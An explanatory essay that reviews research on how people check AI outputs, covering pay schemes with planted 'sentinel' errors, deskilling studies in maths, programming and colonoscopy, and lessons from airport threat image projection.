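|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $5,000 | $500 | 100 | $5 |
| 1% | $50 | $50,000 | $500 | 10 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $500,000 | $500 | 1 | $500 |

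The effort is worth $500 in every row, but the firm pays 10, 100 or 1,000 times that because it also pays for outputs that needed no correction. Besides choosing a less reliable AI, a firm might limit or delay its use of advanced AI, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The last column of the table shows a separate problem that no pay scheme can remove. At an error rate of 0.1%, the worker spends $500 worth of effort to find one error, so checking everything is worthwhile only if an average error does at least $500 of harm.

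More complicated bonuses do not fully solve the pay problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of a worker's outputs, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate, *e*, approaches zero. For a simple bonus, it grows at least in proportion to 1 ÷ *e*. For more complicated rules, they prove only that it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1 ÷ *e*, assuming workers value each extra dollar equally. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1 ÷ *e* rises a hundredfold and its logarithm threefold. The required pay still grows without limit when only a random sample of outputs is checked.

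Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't be negative, which rules out fines. A fine of *c* ÷ *e* for every wrong output would also make checking worthwhile, at no cost to the firm. Few workers would accept a $500 fine for each mistake, but the threat of losing a job may have a similar effect if the employer is likely to discover errors. The paradox is therefore most severe for people paid by the task, such as those who label data for AI companies, and milder for people whose careers depend on not missing a serious mistake.

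### Better AI, less checking and fewer errors

In the calculation above, the worker either checks an output or doesn't. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who also decides how hard to check and whether to use the AI at all. Checking harder finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. When the worker finds an error, she redoes the task herself and may still get it wrong.

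The next table applies their illustrative formulas to a worker who is right 75% of the time on her own and is moderately good at spotting errors. She chooses the option that is best for her after accounting for effort.

| AI wrong | AI errors the worker finds | Final outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 58% | 20% |
| 20% | 44% | 13% |
| 10% | 21% | 8% |
| 6% | 0% | 6% |

The user checks less as the AI improves, and stops completely when it still gets 6% of tasks wrong. Even so, fewer wrong outputs get through with each improvement. In Dell'Acqua's model, a better AI can instead lead to more errors, because checking always reveals the truth in that model, so a drop in checking does more harm. People who check more when they see more errors may therefore not end up making fewer mistakes.

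In the same model, however, a worker who is right 75% of the time but poor at spotting errors will hand the task to an AI that is right only 65% of the time, and accept whatever it produces. This saves her effort but gives her employer more wrong outputs. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in skill can abruptly shift a worker from doing the task herself to delegating it, or from checking the AI's work to passing it on unread.

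### Paying for attention

Yin and colleagues propose paying workers to correct planted errors, so that checking is still rewarded when the AI's own errors become rare. The firm secretly makes the AI give a wrong output on a small share of tasks, called *sentinel tasks*, whose answers the firm already knows, and pays the worker a bonus for each one she corrects. She knows how often these tasks occur but not which ones they are, so she has a reason to check every task.

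Suppose a check costs the worker *c*, a share *r* of tasks are sentinels, and the bonus is *b*. Checking is worthwhile for the worker when *r* × *b* ≥ *c*. If a check costs 50 cents and 5% of tasks are sentinels, the bonus must be at least $10. For 1,000 outputs, that is 50 bonuses, or $500 in total, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. An ordinary accuracy bonus would cost $500,000 at the lower error rate.

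The scheme saves money only if workers can't recognise the sentinels. If they could, they would correct those and pass on everything else unread. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people later corrected, or altering correct outputs. Real mistakes look natural but are in limited supply, while altering outputs is easier but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. The scheme also reduces what workers must be paid to check, but not the effort it takes, so checking is still a waste if the errors are rare and harmless.

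*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that static incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task, while dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance and improved the combined performance of people and AI. It argues that research on over-reliance has concentrated on explanations and individual psychology, and has often overlooked the targets, rewards and accountability rules that people work under.

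Employers could also change the job. Knowledge at Wharton recommends asking people to decide when to trust the AI, rather than to monitor everything it does. In Huang and colleagues' model, training people to spot errors more reliably can raise the value of their work, but it can also backfire because some of them then delegate more. Changing their rewards can have mixed effects for the same reason.

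None of these schemes applies to someone preparing her own talk. She already has to do the checking and live with any mistake, so her interests don't conflict with an employer's.

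## Does checking less today weaken ability tomorrow?

The user preparing her own talk suffers the consequences of any error she misses. After a year of pasting in bridge facts without checking them, she might also find it harder to research a talk or judge a source by herself, and she won't notice until the assistant is unavailable.

Those who think reliance weakens thinking expect it to do so even if the assistant never errs. Those who favour an imperfect tool expect its errors to keep users in practice. Those who defend checking less can accept some loss of skill, provided that users will always have the tool and don't need the skill to supervise it.

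### After-effects, missed learning and deskilling

Deskilling is the lasting loss of an ability. There are other reasons why people who have just lost a tool may do worse than people who never had one. Losing it may disorient them, or they may resent having to make an effort it had spared them. This effect is short and may be gone by the next morning. They may also have practised less while they had the tool, and so not improved as others did.

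To show that a tool causes deskilling, a study needs random assignment, months of use and a test some time after the tool is taken away. No study of an AI assistant seems to have combined all three. The randomised experiments are short and mostly test people within minutes, while the longer studies lack random assignment or a test of unaided ability.

### Giving up sooner on fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, everyone got 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group could use GPT-5 in a chat window for the first 12. The researchers had given the chatbot the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The window then disappeared without warning, and participants worked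 on the last three problems without it. The other group had no AI help on any of the problems. Both groups saw the correct solution after a mistake and could skip any problem. The session took about 13 minutes.

A flaw in this first experiment probably left more weak solvers in the chatbot group. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the chatbot group could pass this test by copying the chatbot's answers. This test and an attention check removed 26% of the unaided group but only 3% of the chatbot group.

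In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with three easy problems before the chatbot appeared. They also gave the unaided group a side panel of solutions it had already seen, so that both groups lost something from the screen before the final problems. The third experiment replaced fractions with reading passages from practice material for the SAT, an American college-entrance exam. The table shows people's results on the last three problems, which everyone did alone.

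| Experiment | Group | Right | Wrong | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first (305 people) | Had the chatbot earlier | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| | Unaided throughout | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Fractions, second (585 people) | Had the chatbot earlier | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| | Unaided throughout | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | Had the chatbot earlier | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| | Unaided throughout | 89% | 10% | 1% |

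In all three experiments, people who had used the chatbot solved fewer problems, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. For fractions, the second figure is more reliable because that experiment was larger and corrected the flaw in the first, and it is less than half the first figure. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.239).

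The extra skipping is about half the size of each shortfall, and someone who skips a problem may still be able to solve it. The researchers had told participants that their pay didn't depend on right answers, so participants had little reason to keep trying. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of reduced persistence and suggest two causes, neither of which requires a loss of ability. After a run of instant answers, unaided work may feel slower and harder. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do.

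The rest of the shortfall may come from the unaided group's practice. In the fraction experiments, they had just worked through 11 or 12 problems before reaching the last ones, and had seen the solutions to those they got wrong.

After the second experiment, people in the chatbot group reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the unaided group. The 12% who said they hadn't used the chatbot solved 89%, 12 points more than the unaided group, although they had done the same work. They probably differed in some other way, such as motivation. The people who asked for answers may have differed too, so asking for answers may not have caused their lower score, even though everyone had done about equally well on the three easy screening problems.

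Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. They cite a trial by Hamsa Bastani and others in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 lowered secondary-school students' later performance without it. The drop was smaller when students used a version designed as a tutor.

Barcaui ran a trial with a longer delay before testing. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports that undergraduates in that trial who studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests several weeks later. A temporary reluctance to work without help can't easily explain a gap that appears after weeks. However, these undergraduates were learning new material, so the trial shows that they retained less of it, not that they lost an ability they already had.

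### Learning a new programming library

Professionals also have to learn on the job, often while using AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for Python programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write a full, correct solution to either task. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then immediately took a quiz on Trio without AI.

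The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper gives the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points is 15% of 27.) They also weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but it makes sense because programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves. People also need debugging skills to catch mistakes in AI-written code. If the result holds up, people who learn a subject with an assistant's help will be less able to check that assistant's work on it.

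Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by what they had asked it to do.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
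| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The people who tried to understand the code did far better on the quiz than those who only wanted it to work, and most of them took only a few minutes longer than the fastest group. But these groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Better programmers may ask more about concepts, in which case they might have done well anyway.

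This experiment measured learning rather than loss of skill, because nobody knew Trio at the start. Shen and Tamkin also mention a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science. The consultants lost the extra ability when they no longer had the AI, and the researchers compared the tool to an exoskeleton. A person who takes off an exoskeleton is neither weaker nor stronger than before they wore it.

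Experiments like these depend on people working unaided when asked to. In two early pilot studies, Shen and Tamkin found that a quarter to a third of participants used AI against instructions, so they moved to a platform where they could watch screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help on the final problems. If one group broke this rule more than the other, the comparison between them would be biased.

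### Making help cheap or expensive

Researchers can't easily order people to think for themselves, but they can change the penalty for getting help and observe the effects. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 American graduates solve puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again for about eight. Each solved puzzle earned one point. Participants with help could ask for the correct position of one object at a time, losing 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no help.

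People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap as when it was expensive (6.7 requests against 3.3). Between the first stage and the last, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute, the measure of skill, rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help.

That order fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the easy-help and no-help groups passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). In the last stage, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the easy-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle and the no-help group took 92. With about 40 people per group, an experiment like this would miss a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time, and the effect in the second fractions experiment was only half that size.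 All three groups improved on average, so at most the help slowed their progress.

Wu and colleagues found a closer link with how long people worked before asking for help. For each additional minute of the 20 that people worked alone, they were an estimated 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster at the end. How often they asked made no difference. But the researchers did not assign people to work alone for longer, and the link became uncertain once they also accounted for which group each person was in. INSEAD Knowledge similarly concludes that skill suffers when AI replaces struggle on problems of suitable difficulty, and recommends limiting AI help on those problems and allowing it freely elsewhere.

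### Endoscopists before and after AI

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when someone who has practised a skill for years starts using AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who regularly used AI performed without it.

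The data come from four Polish centres that began using AI routinely in late 2021, as Reiss explains in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 patients who had colonoscopies without AI, comparing those examined in the three months before its introduction with those examined in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

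Something other than AI could still be responsible, because the study had no comparison group of centres that carried on without it. Other changes over those months, such as a heavier workload, different reasons for referral or the course of the pandemic, could have contributed. The rate also depends heavily on who is tested. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women. When the analysis adjusted for age and sex, the odds were still 31% lower after AI was introduced, but it could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

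Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI on other patients, and a doctor used to a system that marks suspicious growths might scan the screen less carefully without it, but do as well as ever after a reminder. That would be complacency carried over from one patient to the next. Budzyń and colleagues write of a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which could mean lost skill or complacency. To tell which, researchers would have to remind the doctors to look harder, or take the AI away for several months, and see whether their detection recovered.

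Not every study of AI in colonoscopy finds a decline in doctors' skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal". If doctors can learn from what an AI points out, the same tool might improve some doctors' ability to spot growths and weaken that of others, depending on whether they search before the tool marks a growth or wait for it to do so.

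### What surveys can and can't show

Surveys cover far more kinds of work than experiments do. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) summarises one by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they used generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the AI's output reported more. General trust in AI made no significant difference. Workers were reporting on their thinking during a task, so the survey bears more on complacency than on lasting ability.

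Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), the heavier AI users among them offloaded more of their thinking and did worse on measures of critical thinking.

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.41 standard deviations lower on critical thinking, 0.66 lower on reflection (the habit of monitoring one's own understanding) and 0.21 lower on the wish to understand why things work. Students with more experience of AI were no less prone to disengage. Those who enjoyed technology, took risks with it and felt confident using it were more prone to disengage.

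Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that AI use weakens students' habits of thought, and that weaker habits in turn lead to more AI use. But the second effect alone could produce the correlation between AI use and weaker habits.

Heavy AI users could score lower on reasoning tests even if AI had no effect on reasoning. In a hypothetical class of 100, 50 students enjoy hard problems and score 80 on a reasoning test, while the other 50 don't and score 60. If 10 of the first group and 30 of the second use AI heavily, the heavy users will average 65 and everyone else about 73. A survey would show heavy users scoring about eight points lower, but taking their AI away wouldn't change their scores. Lack of time could have a similar effect, since a student with two jobs may use AI more and reflect less on her coursework.

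Another problem is that the students rated both their own AI use and their own habits of thought, in a single questionnaire that took seven to ten minutes. Some students will be more candid than others and will admit both to using AI heavily and to not questioning what they read, which alone would link the two ratings. The questionnaire also didn't measure what students could do without AI. Choudhuri and colleagues did check for distortions from using a single survey, and they say plainly that they found associations, not causes.

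Repeating a survey can show whether AI use or weak habits came first, but only if the same people answer each time. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Respondents' confidence that they could verify answers to difficult problems declined to 68.1% in the third survey.

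Only 21, 36 and 23 people answered the three surveys, some joined or left between surveys, and there was no comparison group. With 23 respondents, one person accounts for more than four percentage points. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and call the results exploratory. People can also lose confidence in their checking without getting worse at it. The respondents' accuracy was 81% on difficult problems and 47.8% on the most complex ones, so some doubt was justified.

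Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 adults write essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, either with a language model, with a search engine or unaided, according to Jolakoski and colleagues. Those who used the language model were worse at quoting from their essays right afterwards. Scalp electrodes also recorded weaker connectivity in this group, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less closely linked.

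These results are not necessarily evidence of damage, though press coverage can make them sound that way. People naturally remember less of a text they didn't compose, and a recording made during a task shows how someone is doing that task, not what they will be able to do next month. Eighteen volunteers returned for a further session in which they switched conditions, but that is too few to settle the matter. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the findings do not establish permanent harm to the brain, and that irreversible decline remains an open question.

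### Would a less accurate tool protect ability?

None of these studies varied how often a tool was wrong and then tested people without it. In the experiments by Liu, Shen and Wu, the help was correct or nearly always correct by design. The endoscopists used a real detection system, but nobody compared them with doctors who had a better or worse one. Deskilling has received little attention from AI researchers. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on it.

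The experiments show that people can learn less or give up sooner even when a tool makes no mistakes. This supports the view that reliance itself is the problem, but it doesn't show whether mistakes would make these effects better or worse. Users of a tool that is wrong a third of the time might get more practice, as Trattner's theory of verification predicts. They might also pick up wrong methods from it, or lose patience with the task.

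The programmers who learned Trio without an assistant seem to have learned debugging by fixing errors in their own code and working out the solutions themselves. The four people who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code scored lowest of all. Someone who finds a mistake in an AI's answer can also just tell it to try again, and these results suggest that doing so will teach her very little.

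The closest thing to a test of a worse tool is an earlier puzzle experiment in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which varied how much the help revealed. The 132 participants did the same kind of puzzle. Two groups could ask for help once per puzzle and lost 0.2 points if they did, while a third group had no help. The help showed one group the positions of three objects and the other the position of only one, which the clues had sometimes already given away. The help was always correct.

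While help was available, the group with strong hints tended to do better than the group without help, but the group with weak hints did not. When everyone later worked alone, people who had received strong hints did about as well as those who had no help. People who had received weak hints did worse, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They had asked for a hint on 22% of the puzzles, despite rating the hints less helpful than the strong-hint group did. They also spent 85% of their time working independently, compared with 95% for people without help. Wu and colleagues suspect that the weak hints interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzles much easier.

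This result counts only a little against the idea that a worse tool preserves its users' ability, because the weak hints revealed little but contained no errors. Nobody had a reason to check them or a chance to learn by catching a mistake.

The strong hints may have harmed the weaker solvers. People who started out weak ended at 2.63 correct placements per minute if they had strong hints, compared with 3.36 if they had no help. Those who started out strong ended at 5.19 with strong hints and 4.82 without help. The weaker solvers asked for strong hints on 37% of the puzzles, compared with 22% for the stronger ones, and spent less time working alone. Yet they were slightly more likely to say they had found a strategy. Each of these subgroups had only about 20 people, so the pattern needs a larger test. If it holds, an accurate tool could do the most harm to the people who have the most to learn,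 while leaving them satisfied with their progress.

Wu and colleagues deliberately kept every hint accurate, because early errors change how much people trust a tool. That would have made it harder to isolate the effect of how much a hint reveals. An experiment on imperfect tools would have to let trust change. It could randomly give people no tool or one that is right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, and tell some of them after each answer whether the tool had erred. It would then test everyone without a tool, immediately and some weeks later, and count skipped problems separately from wrong answers. It would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of the tools.

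## Should a tool make mistakes on purpose?

Designers who think errors keep people alert could give users a weaker model, plant errors in a good model's output and reveal them later, or describe a good model as less reliable than it is. Each proposal depends on different premises, though people often treat them as the same.

The case for a weaker model assumes that people notice its extra errors, that they respond by checking more, and that this checking catches more errors than the weaker model adds. The evidence for these assumptions is poor. Anthis and colleagues found that people who saw more errors were less willing to use a tool, which is different from checking its output. In the missions Gegoff and colleagues studied, people did better with the more accurate aid. Nobody can correct a weak model's extra errors afterwards, either, because nobody knows which outputs are wrong.

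Planting errors avoids that last problem, since the designer has a record of every output the software altered. The proposal assumes that people miss errors partly because errors are rare. If planted errors make errors seem common, people should search harder and find more of the real ones. For this to work, the software must undo each planted error before anyone acts on it, and catching more real errors must be worth the extra time.

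Instead of adding errors, a company could describe a good tool as less reliable than it is. This assumes that people decide how hard to check based on how reliable they think the tool is, and that a description can lower that belief and keep it low. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who underestimates a good AI makes far fewer mistakes. But suppose a company tells users that one answer in five is wrong, when the true figure is one in fifty. A user who believes this and checks 30 answers will expect about six errors, but will more likely than not find none. Users who take the description most seriously will check the most, so they will be the first to discover that it is false.

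### Why people miss rare targets

The idea that rarity causes misses comes from research on visual search, in which people search images for a target, such as a gun in an X-ray of a bag. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

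People who rarely see a target want more evidence before they report one. They also decide sooner that an image contains no target and look at fewer of the objects in it, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose a certain shape is ten times as likely to appear on the X-ray of a bag with a gun as on that of a bag without one. A bag showing that shape has a 91% chance of containing a gun if half of all bags contain one, but only a 9% chance if one bag in 100 does. But a screener who stops looking early misses some guns without having weighed the evidence for them.

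The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and others tried seven remedies in 2007, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find rare targets more often. In that one, the researchers showed people 1,000 X-rays, 2% of which contained a target, and inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. People got feedback on their answers only during the bursts. They then found rare targets about as often as common ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

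Wolfe and others later tried a burst on newly trained airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how the screeners searched five sets of X-rays for guns, knives and bombs, which were rare in every set except the fourth. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe add that the burst made the screeners readier to report a threat and, unlike the 2007 bursts, better at telling threats from harmless objects. All the screeners seem to have seen the sets in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain.

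The carry-over may also be brief. Chen and Howe cite experiments in which the effect of a burst wore off within a few dozen images. A designer who wanted a lasting effect would have to keep planting targets, as many airports already do.

### Fake threats at the airport

Airports use a system called *threat image projection*, which inserts pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied four years of records from a European airport, where 2.9% of bags received a fake threat. The screeners knew the airport monitored them this way. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and immediately saw whether it was fake. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without it; otherwise, staff searched the bag.

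The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that this method could keep people engaged when they oversee automated decisions. It says the unpredictability of the fakes prevents complacency.

The published evidence is more modest. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily find out how often to insert a fake or which fakes work best. Airports typically insert a fake in 1% to 4% of bags. Laboratory researchers use 2% as an example of a rare target, so even with the fakes, screeners may still be missing threats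 because they seldom see one.

Buser and colleagues compared the screeners' results on almost 1.2 million fake threats with those in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle in real prohibited items. Screeners whose catch rate for fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. So the catch rate for fakes reflects how well screeners detect real items, but this doesn't show that the fakes make them better at it.

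Planted errors are also a slow way to measure how carefully people check. An airport needed about 100 fake threats per screener to tell good screeners from weaker ones with even modest reliability, and considerably more before it could fairly send anyone for retraining. If an employer planted an error in one AI output in 20, each worker would have to check 2,000 outputs to see 100 errors. Someone who asks an assistant for ten facts about bridges would see far too few errors for this kind of measurement.

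An X-ray machine differs from an assistant in two larger ways. First, the machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automatic explosive detection, so they gave screeners no advice to follow or reject. The fakes therefore addressed the rarity of threats, not trust in a tool. Second, a screener who misses a fake bomb doesn't let a real one onto a plane, but a user who misses a planted wrong year ends up with it on her slide.

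### People find what the planted targets resemble

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find other rare targets. Students searched 250 screens of Ls for a letter T, which appeared on 10% of the screens. They found a larger share of these original Ts when the researchers mixed in another 50 screens, each containing a T and followed by feedback. False alarms remained very rare.

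The researchers then had new groups look for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students found more of the real targets with that letter but no more of the others. In one experiment where 80% of the planted targets were the same letter, students' detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance.

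Eye tracking helps to explain why. On screens with no target, students searched no more thoroughly when the session included planted targets, looking at about 17 of the 24 letters either way. But they had learned from the planted targets what to look for, so they looked first at letters that resembled the usual target.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that planted errors will make people more alert in general. A designer who planted wrong dates might teach people to check dates but not to notice invented quotations or mistaken premises. Becker and colleagues point out that their letters were deliberately simple and distinct, and that planting several kinds of weapon might help people find weapons in general. In the 2007 experiments, frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a rare gun.

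### Skill or suspicion?

Someone can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or simply by becoming more suspicious. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of how well a person tells targets from everything else:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of targets the person reports and *F* is the share of harmless items they report. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(2%) is −2.05. When a person becomes more suspicious, *H* and *F* both rise, while *d′* stays the same.

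Chen and Howe used this measure to compare two ways of organising a simulated breast-screening programme. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements, as happens in the Australian state of Victoria. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe told participants about them in advance, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

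In the more realistic version, the targets were blurred discs that looked somewhat like tumours. The planted targets probably led people to find more of the real ones (Chen and Howe put the odds at about nine to one), but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. People were no better at telling targets from non-targets, as measured by *d′*, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

Only 13 or 14 people, mostly students, did the first reading under each arrangement. The comparison was also with a pair of readers, whereas a person using an AI assistant normally checks its work alone. The experiment doesn't show whether planting errors would help that person more than not planting them.

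Becker's students caught more targets without raising more false alarms, probably because people rarely mistake an L for a T. Errors in an assistant's work are sometimes as easy to recognize, as when a date contradicts a reliable encyclopedia. Judging whether an argument holds up is more like looking for a blurred disc, because it is easier to see a flaw that isn't there.

### Showing people failures during training

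Designers can also plant errors in training, where nobody will use the output. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, taught engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it missed two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure those students knew about the misses. The others saw it work perfectly.

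The students then ran the system for 100 minutes. Those who had seen the aid miss faults looked up about 19 pieces of information per minute while it reported no problem, compared with 14 for those who had only heard the warning. The first time the aid missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures.

By the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned nearly as much from a single failure on the job as the second had learned from the training. These percentages are rough because the analysis included only 23 students, but the early difference is too large to attribute to chance.

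At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had seen failures in training did no better, because they had seen missed alarms, not wrong diagnoses. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to reject it, so more checking would not have prevented their mistake.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that did the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Like Becker's students with their Ts and Os, they became careful about the kind of failure they had seen.

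So training with failures can help, but it has to cover each kind of failure that matters. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both can be true if "prevent" means "eliminate", since most of the trained students still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

### From X-rays to language models

No one seems to have published a trial in which researchers planted errors in a language model's output, or in code awaiting review, and then counted how many real errors people caught. Researchers have often planted errors in chatbots' answers, as Shaw and Nave did with their puzzles, but they did it to test whether people would accept those errors.

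The closest example is a classroom study, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), in which students wrote settings for their own chatbots and tested them. A separate model rated the settings for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any rating was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply to make it materially wrong but still fluent. The students could stop this only by improving their settings, and nothing on the screen showed that it was happening.

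Every student was exposed to this mechanism, so the study can't show whether it made anyone more careful than an ordinary chatbot would have. The design also gave the most false replies to students who had written the weakest settings, and those students may have been the least able to recognise the errors.

Regulators have started to suggest similar tests for workplaces. *Human review*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information among the ways an organisation might make sure its human reviewers contribute something. The EDPS proposes simulated anomalies for people who oversee automated decisions. Both proposals are for testing staff whose job is to check, which is easier to defend than testing someone who only wanted a list of facts.

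### Twenty real errors and fifty planted ones

There are no trial results to draw on, so the figures in this example are assumed. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong, and a worker catches half of the errors and misses ten. Her employer then plants errors in 50 of the correct outputs, raising the error rate from 2% to 7%, and she responds by catching 80% of all errors. She now misses four real errors and ten planted ones.

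| What the employer does | Real errors that escape | Planted errors that escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plants 50 errors and never reveals them | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Plants 50 errors and undoes them all in time | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Switches to a weaker model that is wrong 7% of the time | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Keeps the good model but says it is wrong 7% of the time | 4 | 0 | 4 |

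If the employer never reveals the planted errors, the scheme does more harm than good, even though the worker has become much better at catching errors. She would have to catch about 86% of all errors, real and planted, to bring the number that escape back down to ten. If the employer undoes every planted error, any improvement in her detection rate is a gain. The scheme breaks even if the employer undoes four of the ten planted errors she missed.

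Using a weaker model has the same effect as planting errors and never revealing them. The employer can't undo the weaker model's extra errors because he doesn't know where they are. In theory, misdescribing the good model works as well as planting errors and undoing them, but only as long as the worker believes the description.

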